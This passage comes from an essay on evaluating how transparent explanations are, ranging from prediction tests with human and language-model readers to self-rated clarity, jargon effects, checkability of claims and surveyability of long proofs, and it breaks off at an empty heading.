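Guessing would be right 50% of the time. People predicted significantly worse with highlights that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct ones, but the difference between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, some people predicted very well and others did little better than chance. Less correct highlights mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well. The study had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the worst highlights were harmful or merely useless.

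The highlights differed between groups only in their position. A reader who noticed exactly where a misplaced highlight was would have understood the explanation correctly but still predicted badly. Forward simulation therefore measures transparency and faithfulness together, so a low score doesn't show which is lacking.

One remedy is to mark the reader's answers against the explanation instead of against the model. Suppose a bank's letter says that an income above €2,000 a month is enough. A reader who concludes that someone with €2,100 would qualify has understood the letter, even if the bank's program would refuse that person. Marking the same answers against the program's decisions would show how far the letter had misled her. Muggleton and colleagues didn't face this problem, because their rules defined the right answers.

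### Software in place of readers

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use software in place of readers. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program on Hase and Bansal's income task. After 16 training examples, the program was right 82% of the time without explanations, 89% with rules from a method called Anchors and 94% with LIME. Hase and Bansal's participants had scored 71%, 76% and 82%, which puts the methods in the same order. But the program received an explanation of each case it had to predict, while people in the forward test saw explanations only of other cases.

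Newer studies use language models as stand-in readers, which can read explanations in ordinary words. In *ConSim* (2025), the stand-in reader first receives a description of the task and perhaps a general explanation of the model under study. It then gets examples of that model's predictions, sometimes with explanations, and finally predicts the model's output for new cases.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended these experiments. Stand-ins had to predict how a model sorted texts into categories, such as biographies by profession. Half the test cases were ones the model had got wrong, so a stand-in that always gave the correct category would score 50%. On several sets of texts, stand-ins given only the task description and category names scored above 70%. They must therefore have matched at least 40% of the model's mistakes,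 perhaps because the same texts misled both.

Explanations slightly improved the predictions of three of the four stand-ins and didn't help the fourth. Poché and colleagues suspect that the stand-ins mostly solved the original task themselves instead of using the explanations. The improvement was clearest for categories that were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

*ConSim* had replaced category names with labels such as "Class_1" to prevent this shortcut, but Poché and colleagues showed that the labels created another one. They tested an "explanation" that only revealed which category each label stood for. It scored higher than every real explanation of its type, although it gave no information about how the model made decisions.

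The stand-ins were fairly small language models, with up to 15 billion parameters, and they did not reason before answering, so larger ones might make better use of explanations. But people can take the same shortcut. Anyone can guess, without reading the bank's explanation, that it will refuse a large loan to someone with no income. How much better readers do than a group without the explanation is therefore more informative than their raw score. Ordinary cases are also a poor test, and Poché and colleagues recommend including more of the cases that the model gets wrong.

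*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares two types of explanation by how much they help a language model, GPT-5-mini, predict a model's answers. Attributions identify the parts of a text that most influenced a model's answer. Self-generated rationales are reasons the model itself writes. Three models answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted how each would answer a different question about the same passage, with and without the explanation. The table gives the range of improvements in GPT-5-mini's predictions across the three models.

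| Explanation of the first answer | Change in exactly correct predictions (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Most influential word or phrase | −1.1 to 0.6 |
| Most influential sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Influential evidence, rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Reasons the model gave after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |

Fluent prose helped much less than a plain template that quoted the most influential sentence. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average improvement from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

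The large gains from step-by-step reasoning may come more from information about the passage than from information about the model. When Hong and Roth used one model's reasoning to predict the other two models' answers, predictions still improved by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for the model that wrote the reasoning. In one of their examples, the second question is when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning includes the observation that the passage never mentions that office. This nearly gives away the answer, a problem Hase and Bansal designed their forward test to avoid.

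Hong and Roth leave open how closely such results match what people would do. A passage that a language model processes easily might still exhaust a human reader, so these tests are better at finding explanations that lack useful information than at finding ones people can't follow.

### Predicting without understanding

Critics of performance measures can object that prediction is different from understanding. A sailor with a tide table can predict high water to the minute without knowing that the Moon affects the tides, while a geologist may understand very well why earthquakes happen and still be unable to predict when the next one will come. The sailor would score higher than the geologist on a test of prediction.

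Baer and colleagues' experiment provides some evidence of prediction without understanding. The researchers asked participants to describe the pattern that the AI used. In the group with fully correct highlights, 23 people got at least 16 of the 20 test graphs right, but only 12 of them described the rule correctly. Nine described a wrong rule and two reported no pattern. Guessing is unlikely to explain their high scores, since someone who guessed would have only about a 0.6% chance of getting 16 or more right.

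Some of those eleven people may have understood more than they could express. An abstract shape is hard to describe, and a person can learn to recognise one without having words for it. Baer and colleagues also suggest that some people may have learned to use the highlight without learning how the AI made decisions.

The experiment provides less evidence that people can understand a rule without predicting well. In the same group, 12 of the 14 people who described the rule correctly also predicted well. With highlights that were 85% correct, only 8 of the 17 who described the rule correctly did, but a person who knows the rule will still make mistakes if the highlight is partly in the wrong place.

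Defenders of performance measures can respond by testing readers on more kinds of task. The sailor would struggle to say what would happen to the tides if the Moon were farther away. The geologist could say which of two cities is more likely to have an earthquake this century, and why. Baer and colleagues similarly hold that an ability such as prediction is evidence of understanding, but that no single ability is the whole of it. Other tasks might include naming the rule, finding a change that would reverse a decision, or noticing when the model has made a mistake.

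This reply is persuasive, but adding tasks at random won't close the gap. Suppose a lender's program uses only income, and a reader wrongly believes it uses postcodes instead. If rich and poor people live in different areas, she will predict most decisions correctly, however many ordinary applicants she sees. The useful cases are those where her rule and the program's give different answers, such as a poor applicant in a rich area. A tester can often guess likely misunderstandings and choose cases to expose them.

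A reader could memorise the answer to every question if the questions involved only six yes-or-no facts, but twenty such facts have more than a million combinations. Someone who gets unfamiliar combinations right, without a table to consult, must be using something much shorter than a list of answers. Good performance on well-chosen new cases is therefore strong evidence of understanding in human readers, though not proof.

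Using several tasks complicates scoring, because people can be good at one and bad at another. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' first experiment, for example, the people who were best at guessing a model's predictions were no better at correcting its worst mistake. Averaging the scores would hide that difference, and there is no obvious reason to give each task the same weight. It makes more sense to report the scores separately, or to choose the task that matters to the reader.

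For CK, that task is deciding whether and how to contest a refusal. The court in Vienna could have people with no special training read either the one-page letter or the three-page letter, then ask them which facts counted against an applicant and what would have changed the result. Their answers would be better evidence of transparency than the number of factors. But however clearly the one-page letter was written, its readers couldn't say how much more an applicant would have had to earn, because only the three-page letter gives the cut-offs.

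## Can readers tell whether they have understood?

Testing readers takes time, and someone has to write good questions. Asking them whether an explanation was clear takes seconds and works for any subject, so a bank could print the question at the bottom of every letter. But these answers measure transparency only if readers can tell whether they have understood.

### What the scales ask

Self-report questions that sound alike can measure different things. For example, a reader might find "the train was late because it was delayed" comprehensible but unsatisfying. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo (2025) had people rate explanations from 1 to 7 on how satisfying and how comprehensible they were. Comprehensibility included whether readers felt they could pick out the essential points and connect the statements. In some experiments, the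 researchers also asked whether the explanation had gaps.

Researchers can instead ask readers about effort, using a load scale. Fred Paas, a Dutch educational psychologist, introduced the simplest one in 1992. After a task, people rate their mental effort on a nine-point scale from "very, very low" to "very, very high". The question is quick enough to repeat after every page, so a researcher can find where the reading gets hard. But a high rating doesn't show why the reader put in more effort. The subject may be difficult, the page may be badly laid out, or the reader may have been interested enough to think harder.

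The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland developed in the 1980s, gives more detail. People rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration, and how badly they think they did. In the original version, they also go through all 15 possible pairs of these and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. The number of times they choose an item is its weight:

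workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

Suppose a customer reading a bank's letter gives 80 for mental demand, 70 for effort, 60 for frustration, 40 for poor performance, 20 for time pressure and 0 for physical demand. With weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, her workload score is 64. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons that set the weights and take a plain average. Her score would then be 45, because physical demand would count for a sixth of it even though it hardly matters in reading.

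Neither scale measures understanding. A reader may report little effort because the text was easy or because she gave up. In 1993, Paas and Jeroen van Merriënboer suggested combining effort ratings with test results:

efficiency = (performance − effort) ÷ √2

Test scores and effort are both measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Suppose readers of a short letter get average test scores with effort one standard deviation below average, while readers of a long letter score one standard deviation above average with average effort. Both letters have an efficiency of 0.71, although readers of the long one understood more. It is therefore better to report test scores and effort separately, alongside efficiency.

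### How a zipper works

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own understanding comes from experiments Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. People learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zipper and a can opener. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Finally, they rated their understanding again.

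In several versions of the experiment, people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain than before. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. *Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) tested 48 children in each of three school grades. Second and fourth graders showed the illusion for devices but not for procedures.

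Psychologists disagree about what the drop in ratings means. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people asked how a device works may instead answer the easier question of how to use it. Someone who asks how a wireless speaker works usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves carry sound. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, similarly object that the two ratings may draw on different kinds of knowledge. If so, part of the drop comes from a change in what people think the question means. Meyers and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. This could mean that trying to explain anything makes people more modest, whether or not they discover a particular gap.

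These experiments are also about what people already knew, not about a text they had just read. However, *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that learners are especially likely to overestimate their understanding just after hearing an explanation, for example in an online video.

Even if readers overestimate how well they understand, their ratings can still be used to compare explanations. If all readers rate their understanding one point too high, the clearer of two explanations will still get the higher average. The ratings become misleading when one explanation inflates them more than another.

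### Candles and jargon

Jargon can inflate ratings in this way. Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people. In the first, 737 people read circular explanations, which restate what they are supposed to explain. One question was why scented candles cause bladder cancer. The plain answer was that burning them changes how bladder cells replicate, leading to cancer. Other versions added a technical phrase about "base excision repair" or replaced some of the ordinary words with it. Two more experiments used explanations that gave part or all of the mechanism.

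The table shows how much jargon changed the average ratings on the seven-point scales. A dash means that the change was not statistically significant.

| Explanation | Satisfaction, jargon added | Satisfaction, jargon replacing plain words | Comprehensibility, jargon added | Comprehensibility, jargon replacing plain words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular | +0.68 | +0.40 | – | −0.48 |
| Partial | – | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.94 |
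| Complete | – | −0.39 | −0.55 | −0.83 |

Cruz and Lombrozo found that when jargon replaced plain words in a circular explanation, people found it harder to comprehend but more satisfying. The explanation contained no mechanism, so they can't have learned one from it. Some readers might have recognised the technical terms, so the researchers repeated the test with invented ones, such as "dryholysis" instead of "hydrolysis", and satisfaction still rose.

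Cruz and Lombrozo think that people notice the gap in a plain circular explanation but assume that jargon fills it. Their view is supported by the finding that people reported fewer gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon. The credit agency that told CK it had given equal weight to certain data might therefore have satisfied her more by also naming a statistical method, without telling her anything she could use.

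Making readers do something with an explanation reduces the effect of jargon on how they rate it. In one experiment, 512 people rated circular explanations, wrote explanations of their own, and then rated the originals again. They rated the explanations with jargon about 1.1 points higher than those without it the first time, and about 0.5 points higher the second time.

The same people predicted, before and after writing, how good another person would think their own explanation was, and 421 others later rated a selection of these explanations. Most people who had read jargon left it out of their own explanations. For explanations based on originals with jargon, predictions made before writing were almost unrelated to the ratings (a correlation of 0.06), and those made afterwards had a correlation of 0.16. For explanations based on plain originals, the correlation rose from 0.15 to 0.30.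 Even 0.30 accounts for only 9% of the variation in ratings, so people remained poor judges of their own explanations.

On average, however, they underestimated the ratings they would get from other people. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Other people's ratings were not a reliable standard either, because the raters also gave higher scores to explanations that kept the jargon.

### Preferring the less useful explanation

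Readers may also prefer an explanation that helps them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether each meal was above a certain share of fat and gave an explanation. It was wrong about six of the meals. For half the meals, the explanation was four pictures of meals that the AI classed as similar, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients that the AI had recognised.

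Two experiments tested an AI that judged the fat content of food and explained its decisions with either pictures of other food or lists of ingredients. In one, 183 people knew the true fat content and predicted what the AI would decide. In the other, people judged the fat content themselves after seeing the AI's recommendation and explanation. People trusted and preferred the pictures when predicting the AI's decisions, but the ingredient lists when making their own, even though the pictures helped them recognise the AI's mistakes better. For example, the AI matched churros and chocolate sauce with pictures of sweet potato fries and barbecue sauce, so anyone who compared the pictures could see what had gone wrong.

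Trust and preference are not the same as feeling that one has understood, so this is only indirect evidence about ratings of clarity. It does suggest that researchers shouldn't apply ratings from one task to another. The researchers also asked some people to think aloud while making decisions, and suspected that this made them try harder than usual. Readers who have to report on their understanding as they go may therefore read differently from those who just read.

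Buçinca and colleagues also cite an experiment by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani in which people trusted a biased model almost ten times as much when they saw misleading explanations as when they saw truthful ones that revealed the bias.

The amount of detail can affect ratings too. Ferguson, Franklin and Lagnado (2022), in *Explanations that backfire*, divided 573 people into eight groups. Each group considered an AI that either decided which patients to treat first or predicted whether offenders would commit another crime. The groups received no explanation, an opaque one, a simple one or a detailed one. Opaque explanations reduced people's trust and their sense of having understood. Simple explanations had stronger effects on both than detailed ones, although they contained less information. The level of explanation made no difference to how fair people thought the AI was.

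Ferguson and colleagues discuss information overload as a reason for the weaker effects of detailed explanations. Alternatively, a detailed explanation may make readers aware of how much there is to know, so they feel less sure even if they have learned more. Ratings alone can't separate these two accounts, but a few test questions might. A three-page letter might leave CK less confident that she had understood than a one-page letter would, but better able to contest the refusal.

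### When a feeling of clarity ends the inquiry

In *The Seductions of Clarity*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2021) suggests why the feeling of having understood might be dangerous as well as unreliable. Nguyen uses "clarity" to mean this feeling, not a property of a text. People have many questions to settle and little time, so they need a sign that they have thought about one enough. Nguyen hypothesizes that the feeling of clarity is such a sign, just as confusion is a sign to keep thinking. The sign is bound to be fallible, because people use it to avoid the exhaustive investigation they would need to be sure they had fully understood. Anyone who can produce the feeling without the understanding can therefore get people to stop thinking before they notice the flaws in an explanation.

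A manipulator can imitate the feeling of understanding. People who understand a subject can quickly classify new cases, connect them and explain them to others. A conspiracy theory gives its followers the same sense of ease, since they can fit almost any event into the plot and assume that any critic is part of it. Its author can also leave out complications that an honest writer has to include.

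The feeling of understanding can arise without anyone intending to deceive. Nguyen once worked at a university that automatically used class test scores to rate departments, then used those ratings as evidence that it was fulfilling its "core values". Lecturers could easily see how the measures connected and use them to justify their courses, whether or not the scores measured education well. A single transparency score might be just as appealing, and discourage people from asking what it measured.

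The evidence for this hypothesis is mostly indirect. Experiments show that people are more likely to believe statements that are familiar or printed in a legible font. Nguyen draws on these results and on historical and sociological studies, but says they only make the hypothesis plausible and that it needs more empirical research.

One way to test Nguyen's claim would be to write two versions of an explanation with the same mistake, one much smoother than the other, and let readers of each ask as many questions as they like. If the claim is right, readers of the smoother version should ask fewer questions and miss the mistake more often.

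Cruz and Lombrozo's results only partly fit the hypothesis. Jargon made circular explanations more satisfying, but in several of their experiments it also made people more inclined to consult an expert before deciding whether the explanation was true. Satisfaction evidently doesn't always make people want to stop inquiring. However, jargon didn't make the explanations any easier to follow, so this is not a direct test of Nguyen's claim.

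If Nguyen is right, ratings of clarity will become less useful once writers try to raise them. Suppose half the readers of a bank's letter understand it, and that 80% of those who understand it and 40% of those who don't call it clear. Then two thirds of the readers who call it clear understand it. If the bank rewrites the letter so that no more readers understand it, but 80% of those who don't also call it clear, that share falls to half. This is the same as the share among all readers, so a reader's rating no longer helps predict whether they understood.

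J.D. Trout, another philosopher, thinks that scientists should largely ignore the feeling of understanding and judge explanations by how well they predict. Nguyen accepts that this may suit scientists, who can work on a question for generations, but doubts that it helps people who have to make everyday decisions quickly. Nguyen suggests that these people learn to be suspicious of ideas that seem too clear and explain everything too easily. This may be good advice for a reader, but an evaluator can't turn it into a score by marking down explanations that readers find clear, because many of those are correct.

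### When the writer is fooled as well

Writers also judge whether an explanation has worked, often from what readers tell them. In *Double Illusion of Transparency* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, recalls promoting Bayes' theorem in an online chat room in 2002. One enthusiastic listener went around telling people that Bayes was "the secret of the universe", a phrase he had picked up from Yudkowsky. When the listener failed to follow a later point, Yudkowsky went back through the prerequisites one by one. He found that the listener couldn't work out how likely a yellow fruit was to be a banana, and kept confusing this with how likely a banana was to be yellow.

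The two probabilities can be very different. Suppose that 10% of the fruit in a bowl are bananas, and that 90% of the bananas and 20% of the other fruit are yellow. A banana has a 90% chance of being yellow, but a yellow fruit has only a one-in-three chance of being a banana, because 9% of the fruit are yellow bananas and 18% are other yellow fruit.

Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that the listener understood his words as he meant them. When the listener repeated them in a slightly different order, Yudkowsky also wrongly assumed that the listener meant the same thing by them. Each could therefore take the other's agreement as confirmation that the explanation had worked.

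A commenter on the post recalls taking a group of gifted 13-year-olds through a proof that some infinite sets are larger than others. The students seemed to follow every step, then objected to the conclusion because "infinity is infinity".

Bank staff can make the same mistake if they draft a letter explaining a decision, ask a few customers whether it is clear, and trust the answer. Asking the customers to paraphrase the letter would not help much, since they might only rearrange its sentences. The staff would learn more by asking a question the letter doesn't answer directly, such as whether paying off a credit card would have changed the decision.

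### What readers can usefully report

Readers do notice some failures to understand. People who heard the laundry passage without knowing its topic remembered little of it and rated their comprehension low. Comprehensibility ratings also mostly fell when Cruz and Lombrozo added jargon to explanations. So although a writer should ask a follow-up question when a reader says she understands, he should usually believe her when she says she is lost. Asking which sentence confused her is more useful still, because the writer can then fix it.

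Ratings are also a reasonable way to measure effort, since two readers may get the same answers right even though one found the text easy and the other found it exhausting. But effort ratings depend on more than the text. For example, the participants in Lage and colleagues' study may have disliked anything that slowed down their paid work.

Asking readers whether they are willing to read on is also useful, though it is better to record how far they actually read. A customer who finds a letter tedious may stop on the first page, even if she would have understood the rest. NASA-TLX measures frustration separately, and a high score may be an early sign that a reader will stop.

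Some organisations mainly want to know how people feel about a system. Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Good Explanation for Algorithmic Transparency*, measured people's sense of having understood, their trust and their intention to use AI systems, partly to help managers encourage trust and adoption. Self-report suits that purpose because customers' trust affects whether they use a product, even when the trust is misplaced. But a court deciding whether CK can contest a refusal needs to know what she can work out from the letter. If it also wants her opinion of the letter, it should ask after she has tried to use it.

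## Is an explanation transparent if the reader cannot check it?

A reader can follow every sentence of an explanation, answer questions about it and call it clear, and still have no way to check whether it is true. CK could easily have understood a letter that gave her six factors and their weights. To check whether the agency had used those weights, she would have needed something to compare them with, which is why the expert in her case asked for scores from the months around her own.

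Some writers think an explanation is inadequate until its reader can carry out this sort of check. A reader can understand a claim without being able to check it, or the reverse. Anyone can understand the claim that a lender treats all applicants fairly, but few customers could test it. A computer may take a second to check a proof written for it, while the person running the check understands none of the proof.

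### Writing for readers who want to check

In *Epistemic Legibility*, Elizabeth Van Nostrand (2022) describes spot-checking nonfiction books by picking out some of their claims and looking up whether the evidence supports them. She used to call a book easy to read if she could understand its claims with little work. Once she started spot-checking, she wanted books to make clear which claims their conclusions depended on and how to check them, a property she calls epistemic legibility.

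One of her examples is a precise figure for England's GDP in 1700, with a named method for interpreting tax records and a reference. She made up the number by hitting her keyboard, but the claim is still legible because a critic would know where to look for the mistake. "Historically, England was rich" is not legible, because nobody can tell what would count against it. "Historically, England was richer than France" is somewhere in between.

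Legibility is therefore separate from correctness. Van Nostrand thinks the psychologist Carol Dweck's book *Mindset* is very wrong, but she can identify where she disagrees because Dweck described her experiments down to the words of praise the children heard. By contrast, early in the covid pandemic, health agencies denied that the virus was airborne, saying its particles were larger than 5 microns. The claim was easy to understand, but it was hard to check because the agencies gave no source. According to Van Nostrand, a researcher eventually spent dozens to hundreds of hours tracing the figure, which probably came from studies of tuberculosis.

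An explanation can be detailed without being legible. Van Nostrand describes advertisements for alternative medicine that give exact numbers of neurons, with citations, and then imply without explanation that a pill will help. She also had trouble with James C. Scott's *Against the Grain*, a book about the earliest states that labels its sources and conclusions unusually well. She couldn't check Scott's date for the first walled, territorial state because he hadn't defined "state" anywhere in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters. A count of citations would have given the book a high score without detecting the missing definition.

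She asks writers to make clear what they believe, replace words like "a lot" with numbers, name their evidence and make it easy to find, and show how they got from the evidence to the conclusion. Writers should also say which examples are evidence and which only illustrate a point. An example is evidence if learning that it was false would change the writer's mind.

Luke Muehlhauser (2017) makes similar requests under the name "reasoning transparency" in a guide he wrote for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. He wants readers to be able to work out how much an analysis should change their views. He mainly recommends that writers open with a summary that links to the supporting sections, indicate which considerations matter most, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what supports it.

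The support for a claim can be weak as long as the writer describes it honestly. Muehlhauser lists kinds of support ranging from careful study of research he feels qualified to assess, to shallow skimming, to a source he no longer remembers. In a report on insomnia, he gave some cost estimates that he said came from vague memories of conversations and could be wrong by a factor of ten. Nobody can check those memories, but the reader learns how little weight to put on the estimates. In the same report, he wrote that he had found about 70 reviews of the evidence and thought the list fairly complete. He added in a footnote that he was 70% confident he had missed fewer than five reviews of a specified kind. A reader could check this by searching for missing reviews and counting them.

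All this takes time. Muehlhauser's extreme case is a review of the Against Malaria Foundation by GiveWell, which recommends charities to the public. The review has 125 endnotes, and he thinks most analysts shouldn't go so far. Karnofsky (2016), in *Update on How We're Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing*, likewise thinks that explaining every decision almost completely is a suitable goal for GiveWell but not for Open Philanthropy. Measuring the burden on the reader by word count would include the endnotes, although anyone who trusts the review can skip them.

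### Turning checkability into a score

Neither Van Nostrand nor Muehlhauser provides a scale. Van Nostrand thinks people need common standards for how much legibility each purpose requires, but leaves those standards to the communities that would use them.

One possible score is the time an independent checker needs to settle a claim. An analyst would list the claims the conclusion depends on, pick some at random, and record how long the checker takes and how many she can't settle. This would have exposed the 5-micron figure and the undefined "state". But someone has to choose the list, and a writer could hide the decisive step by never stating it as a claim.

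Planting errors avoids part of this problem. Some readers get a correct explanation, others get a version with a mistake in it, and each reader accepts or rejects what she has read:

checkability = (share who accept the correct version) − (share who accept the flawed version)

If 90% of readers accept one bank's letter when it is correct and 85% accept it when it is wrong, the letter scores 5 points, the difference between the two rates. If the figures for another bank's letter are 70% and 20%, it scores 50. The first letter is more convincing, but whether readers accept it hardly depends on whether it is correct.

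The score will vary with the reader's time and resources as well as with the text. One commenter on Van Nostrand's post imagined a computer scientist in prison who reads a book on encryption and understands all of it. She can't check it, because she has no internet access and the library won't pay for the articles the book cites. After her release, she checks it easily. Van Nostrand replied that the book was legible all along, since its author had shown the prisoner what to look up. That reply makes sense as a judgement of the author, but the commenter's version is more useful to someone who has to decide from a prison cell whether to rely on the book.

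### Experts who can't give their reasons

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit warns in *limits to legibility* that a strong demand for checkable reasons can make people's judgement worse. His main example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. AlphaGo searches through possible sequences of moves, each of which a person can read as a series of board positions. It also uses a neural network to estimate how promising a position is. The estimate reflects a huge number of past games, and it is extremely difficult to explain how it depends on any particular ones. A person could therefore inspect some of AlphaGo's reasons, but not the most important ones.

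Kulveit thinks human experts are similar. They can describe some of their steps, but much of their skill is trained intuition that they can't examine. If others insist on explicit reasons, experts may invent arguments for conclusions they reached in another way. When someone refutes one of these arguments, the expert may abandon a sound judgement that never depended on it. Insisting on explicit reasons may also lead experts to make worse decisions, as a Go master would if he played only the moves he could best justify.

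Kulveit illustrates this with a conversation between A and B about whether to teach someone a productivity system. B has a feeling that it won't help. When A presses for reasons, B cites some research from two Twitter threads, A objects that the studies are weak, and B gives in. In the version Kulveit prefers, B admits to having no transparent explanation, but adds that the feeling is based on experience with about a hundred people and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time.

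A can use B's track record only if she also knows how well a simple guess would have done. For example, if 70% of people abandon any new productivity system, someone who always predicts failure will be right 70% of the time without knowing anything about the person.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill earlier raised a concern similar to Kulveit's about invented arguments. In *Transparency is Surveillance*, Nguyen summarises her as arguing that transparency forces people to conceal their real reasons and invent others for the public. Nguyen develops the argument for cases where the public oversees experts. For instance, a doctor who must justify each decision to a committee of non-doctors might choose the treatment that is easiest to defend.

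Several commenters on *limits to legibility* doubted that the Go example carries over to other fields. Go masters have won many games, so outsiders can easily confirm their expertise, and the masters have had many chances to correct their intuitions. Intuitions about the future of AI are not tested this way. Kulveit answered that one can still look at a person's past arguments and research, though he considers this roughly as hard as judging expertise in advanced mathematics or philosophy. A beginner would therefore have very little basis for judging.

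Another commenter feared that people would cite their intuition and track record when their argument was unclear, then ask to be judged on the argument's merits when their track record was poor. A third pointed out that a desire for status can influence an expert's intuition without the expert noticing. In that case, pressure to give reasons may help others see the bad judgement.

The most constructive reply came from a chess player who uses a computer program to study puzzles. When the player doesn't understand the recommended move, the program can play on from any alternative the player suggests and show that it loses. The player can then confirm that the recommended move is better, but still has to work out why. The program doesn't need to understand the move in Kulveit's sense to make this check possible. AlphaGo could also supply a few sequences chosen to agree with its network's estimate,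 but Kulveit warns that these might convince people while giving them only a superficial idea of the reasons. The chess player's method is safer because the player chooses which alternatives to test.

Kulveit's disagreement with the people he criticises is smaller than it seems. Muehlhauser's list of acceptable support includes a general intuition about how the world works, and Van Nostrand accepts a gut feeling as long as the writer labels it. Kulveit also wants the label to describe the experience behind the intuition, but all three would object to B's Twitter threads.

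### Proofs too long to survey

When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976, mathematicians faced a similar choice between understanding a result and trusting a reliable process. The theorem is that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Their proof reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 cases, which took a computer more than a thousand hours to check. No one could have repeated that work by hand.

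The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians who accepted the four-colour theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. In his account, a proof is convincing, can be written out formally, and is surveyable, which means a mathematician can look it over and verify it. Nobody had surveyed the computer's part of the four-colour proof. Mathematicians believed it because they had evidence that computers are reliable, much as a physicist trusts an instrument.

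Tymoczko imagined a community of Martian mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. Simon proves many theorems in the ordinary way, then begins to announce results whose proofs are too long for anyone else to follow. The others accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko saw little logical difference between appealing to Simon and appealing to a computer, although people have much better reasons to trust computers. Simon resembles Kulveit's Go master, whose judgements may be excellent but are supported only by his past successes.

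Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that surveyability isn't part of what makes something a proof, so a proof that nobody can read is still a proof. People survey a proof to find out whether it is one, and he thought computers gave them a new way to do so. This is a good account of what a proof is, but it doesn't help a reader who wants the proof to show her why the theorem is true.

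O. Bradley Bassler (2006), in *The Surveyability of Mathematical Proof*, distinguished two kinds of surveyability that the earlier debate had treated as one. A proof is locally surveyable if a reader can check each step, and globally surveyable if she can understand how the whole argument works. An argument with a million simple steps may be locally surveyable but not globally surveyable. At a minute a step, a reader who worked 2,000 hours a year would finish in a little over eight years. If she got only one step in 10,000 wrong, she would make about 100 mistakes on average, and she might finish without understanding how the whole argument works.

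A reader can also understand a proof without being able to check it. A mathematician may grasp the strategy of the four-colour proof in an afternoon: any map that needed five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement from a fixed list, and none of those arrangements can occur in the smallest such map. She then knows how the proof works but has to take the list on trust. A narrow proof, one that never requires the reader to hold many lines in mind at once, guarantees neither understanding nor the ability to check, since it could still be millions of lines long.

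In 1997 Neil Robertson and three colleagues published a simpler proof of the four colour theorem, with 633 cases, which also relied on a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a program called Coq checked every logical step, including the computations. Anyone who doubts the theorem now has to trust much less, mainly that Coq's small core is correct and that the theorem is stated correctly. But Gonthier's proof doesn't help an ordinary reader understand any better why four colours are enough.

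### What a community knows and no member does

Paul Humphreys defines opacity relative to what a person knows at a given time. He calls a process essentially opaque to someone if her nature prevents her from ever knowing everything relevant to how it works. An unread letter is opaque to CK only until she reads it, whereas the thousand hours of computation are essentially opaque to any human who has to go through them alone.

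A group of people can check some arguments that are too long for one person. A hundred people who each checked 10,000 steps could finish the million-step argument in about a month. Mathematicians worked in roughly this way on the classification of finite simple groups. The original proof ran to many thousands of pages by about a hundred authors, and very few people, if any, have read all of it.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar point about laptops in 2020, when he discussed Daniel Filan's hopes for understanding neural networks. Despite years of training in computer science, Shah didn't think he understood in detail how a laptop works. He would have been shocked to meet anyone who understood how one loads a website, down to the electronic switches. Humanity as a whole does understand laptops, which were designed to be understandable and have good teaching materials. Neural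 networks have none of these advantages, so Shah expected them to be much harder to understand.

Filan replied that nobody has to understand every switch, or even every subsystem, as long as some people understand each subsystem well and others understand how the subsystems combine. He counted laptops as transparent to the companies that make them. Shah eventually agreed that the example had overstated the problem. Shah had wanted to show that such understanding is hard, not that one person must have all of it.

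Even if a group of experts could check an explanation, a reader can't assume that anyone has, because checking may be too expensive. In a rough calculation, Shah estimated that training one image-recognition network cost about $50, while the research that had gone into understanding such a network cost about $2.5 million, or 50,000 times as much. The figures are from 2020, and he expected later efforts to cost less because researchers would already know what to look for.

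If transparency belongs to a group, the group's members also have to trust one another. An engineer who relies on a colleague's account of the memory chip is much like Tymoczko's Martians, except that she could learn about the chip herself if she had a reason to. CK can rely on other people in a similar way. The Court of Justice ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see. A judge could then confirm that the agency's letter is accurate without showing CK the formula. The court could check the letter and CK could understand it, though no single reader would have done both.

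### Flaws that nobody can find

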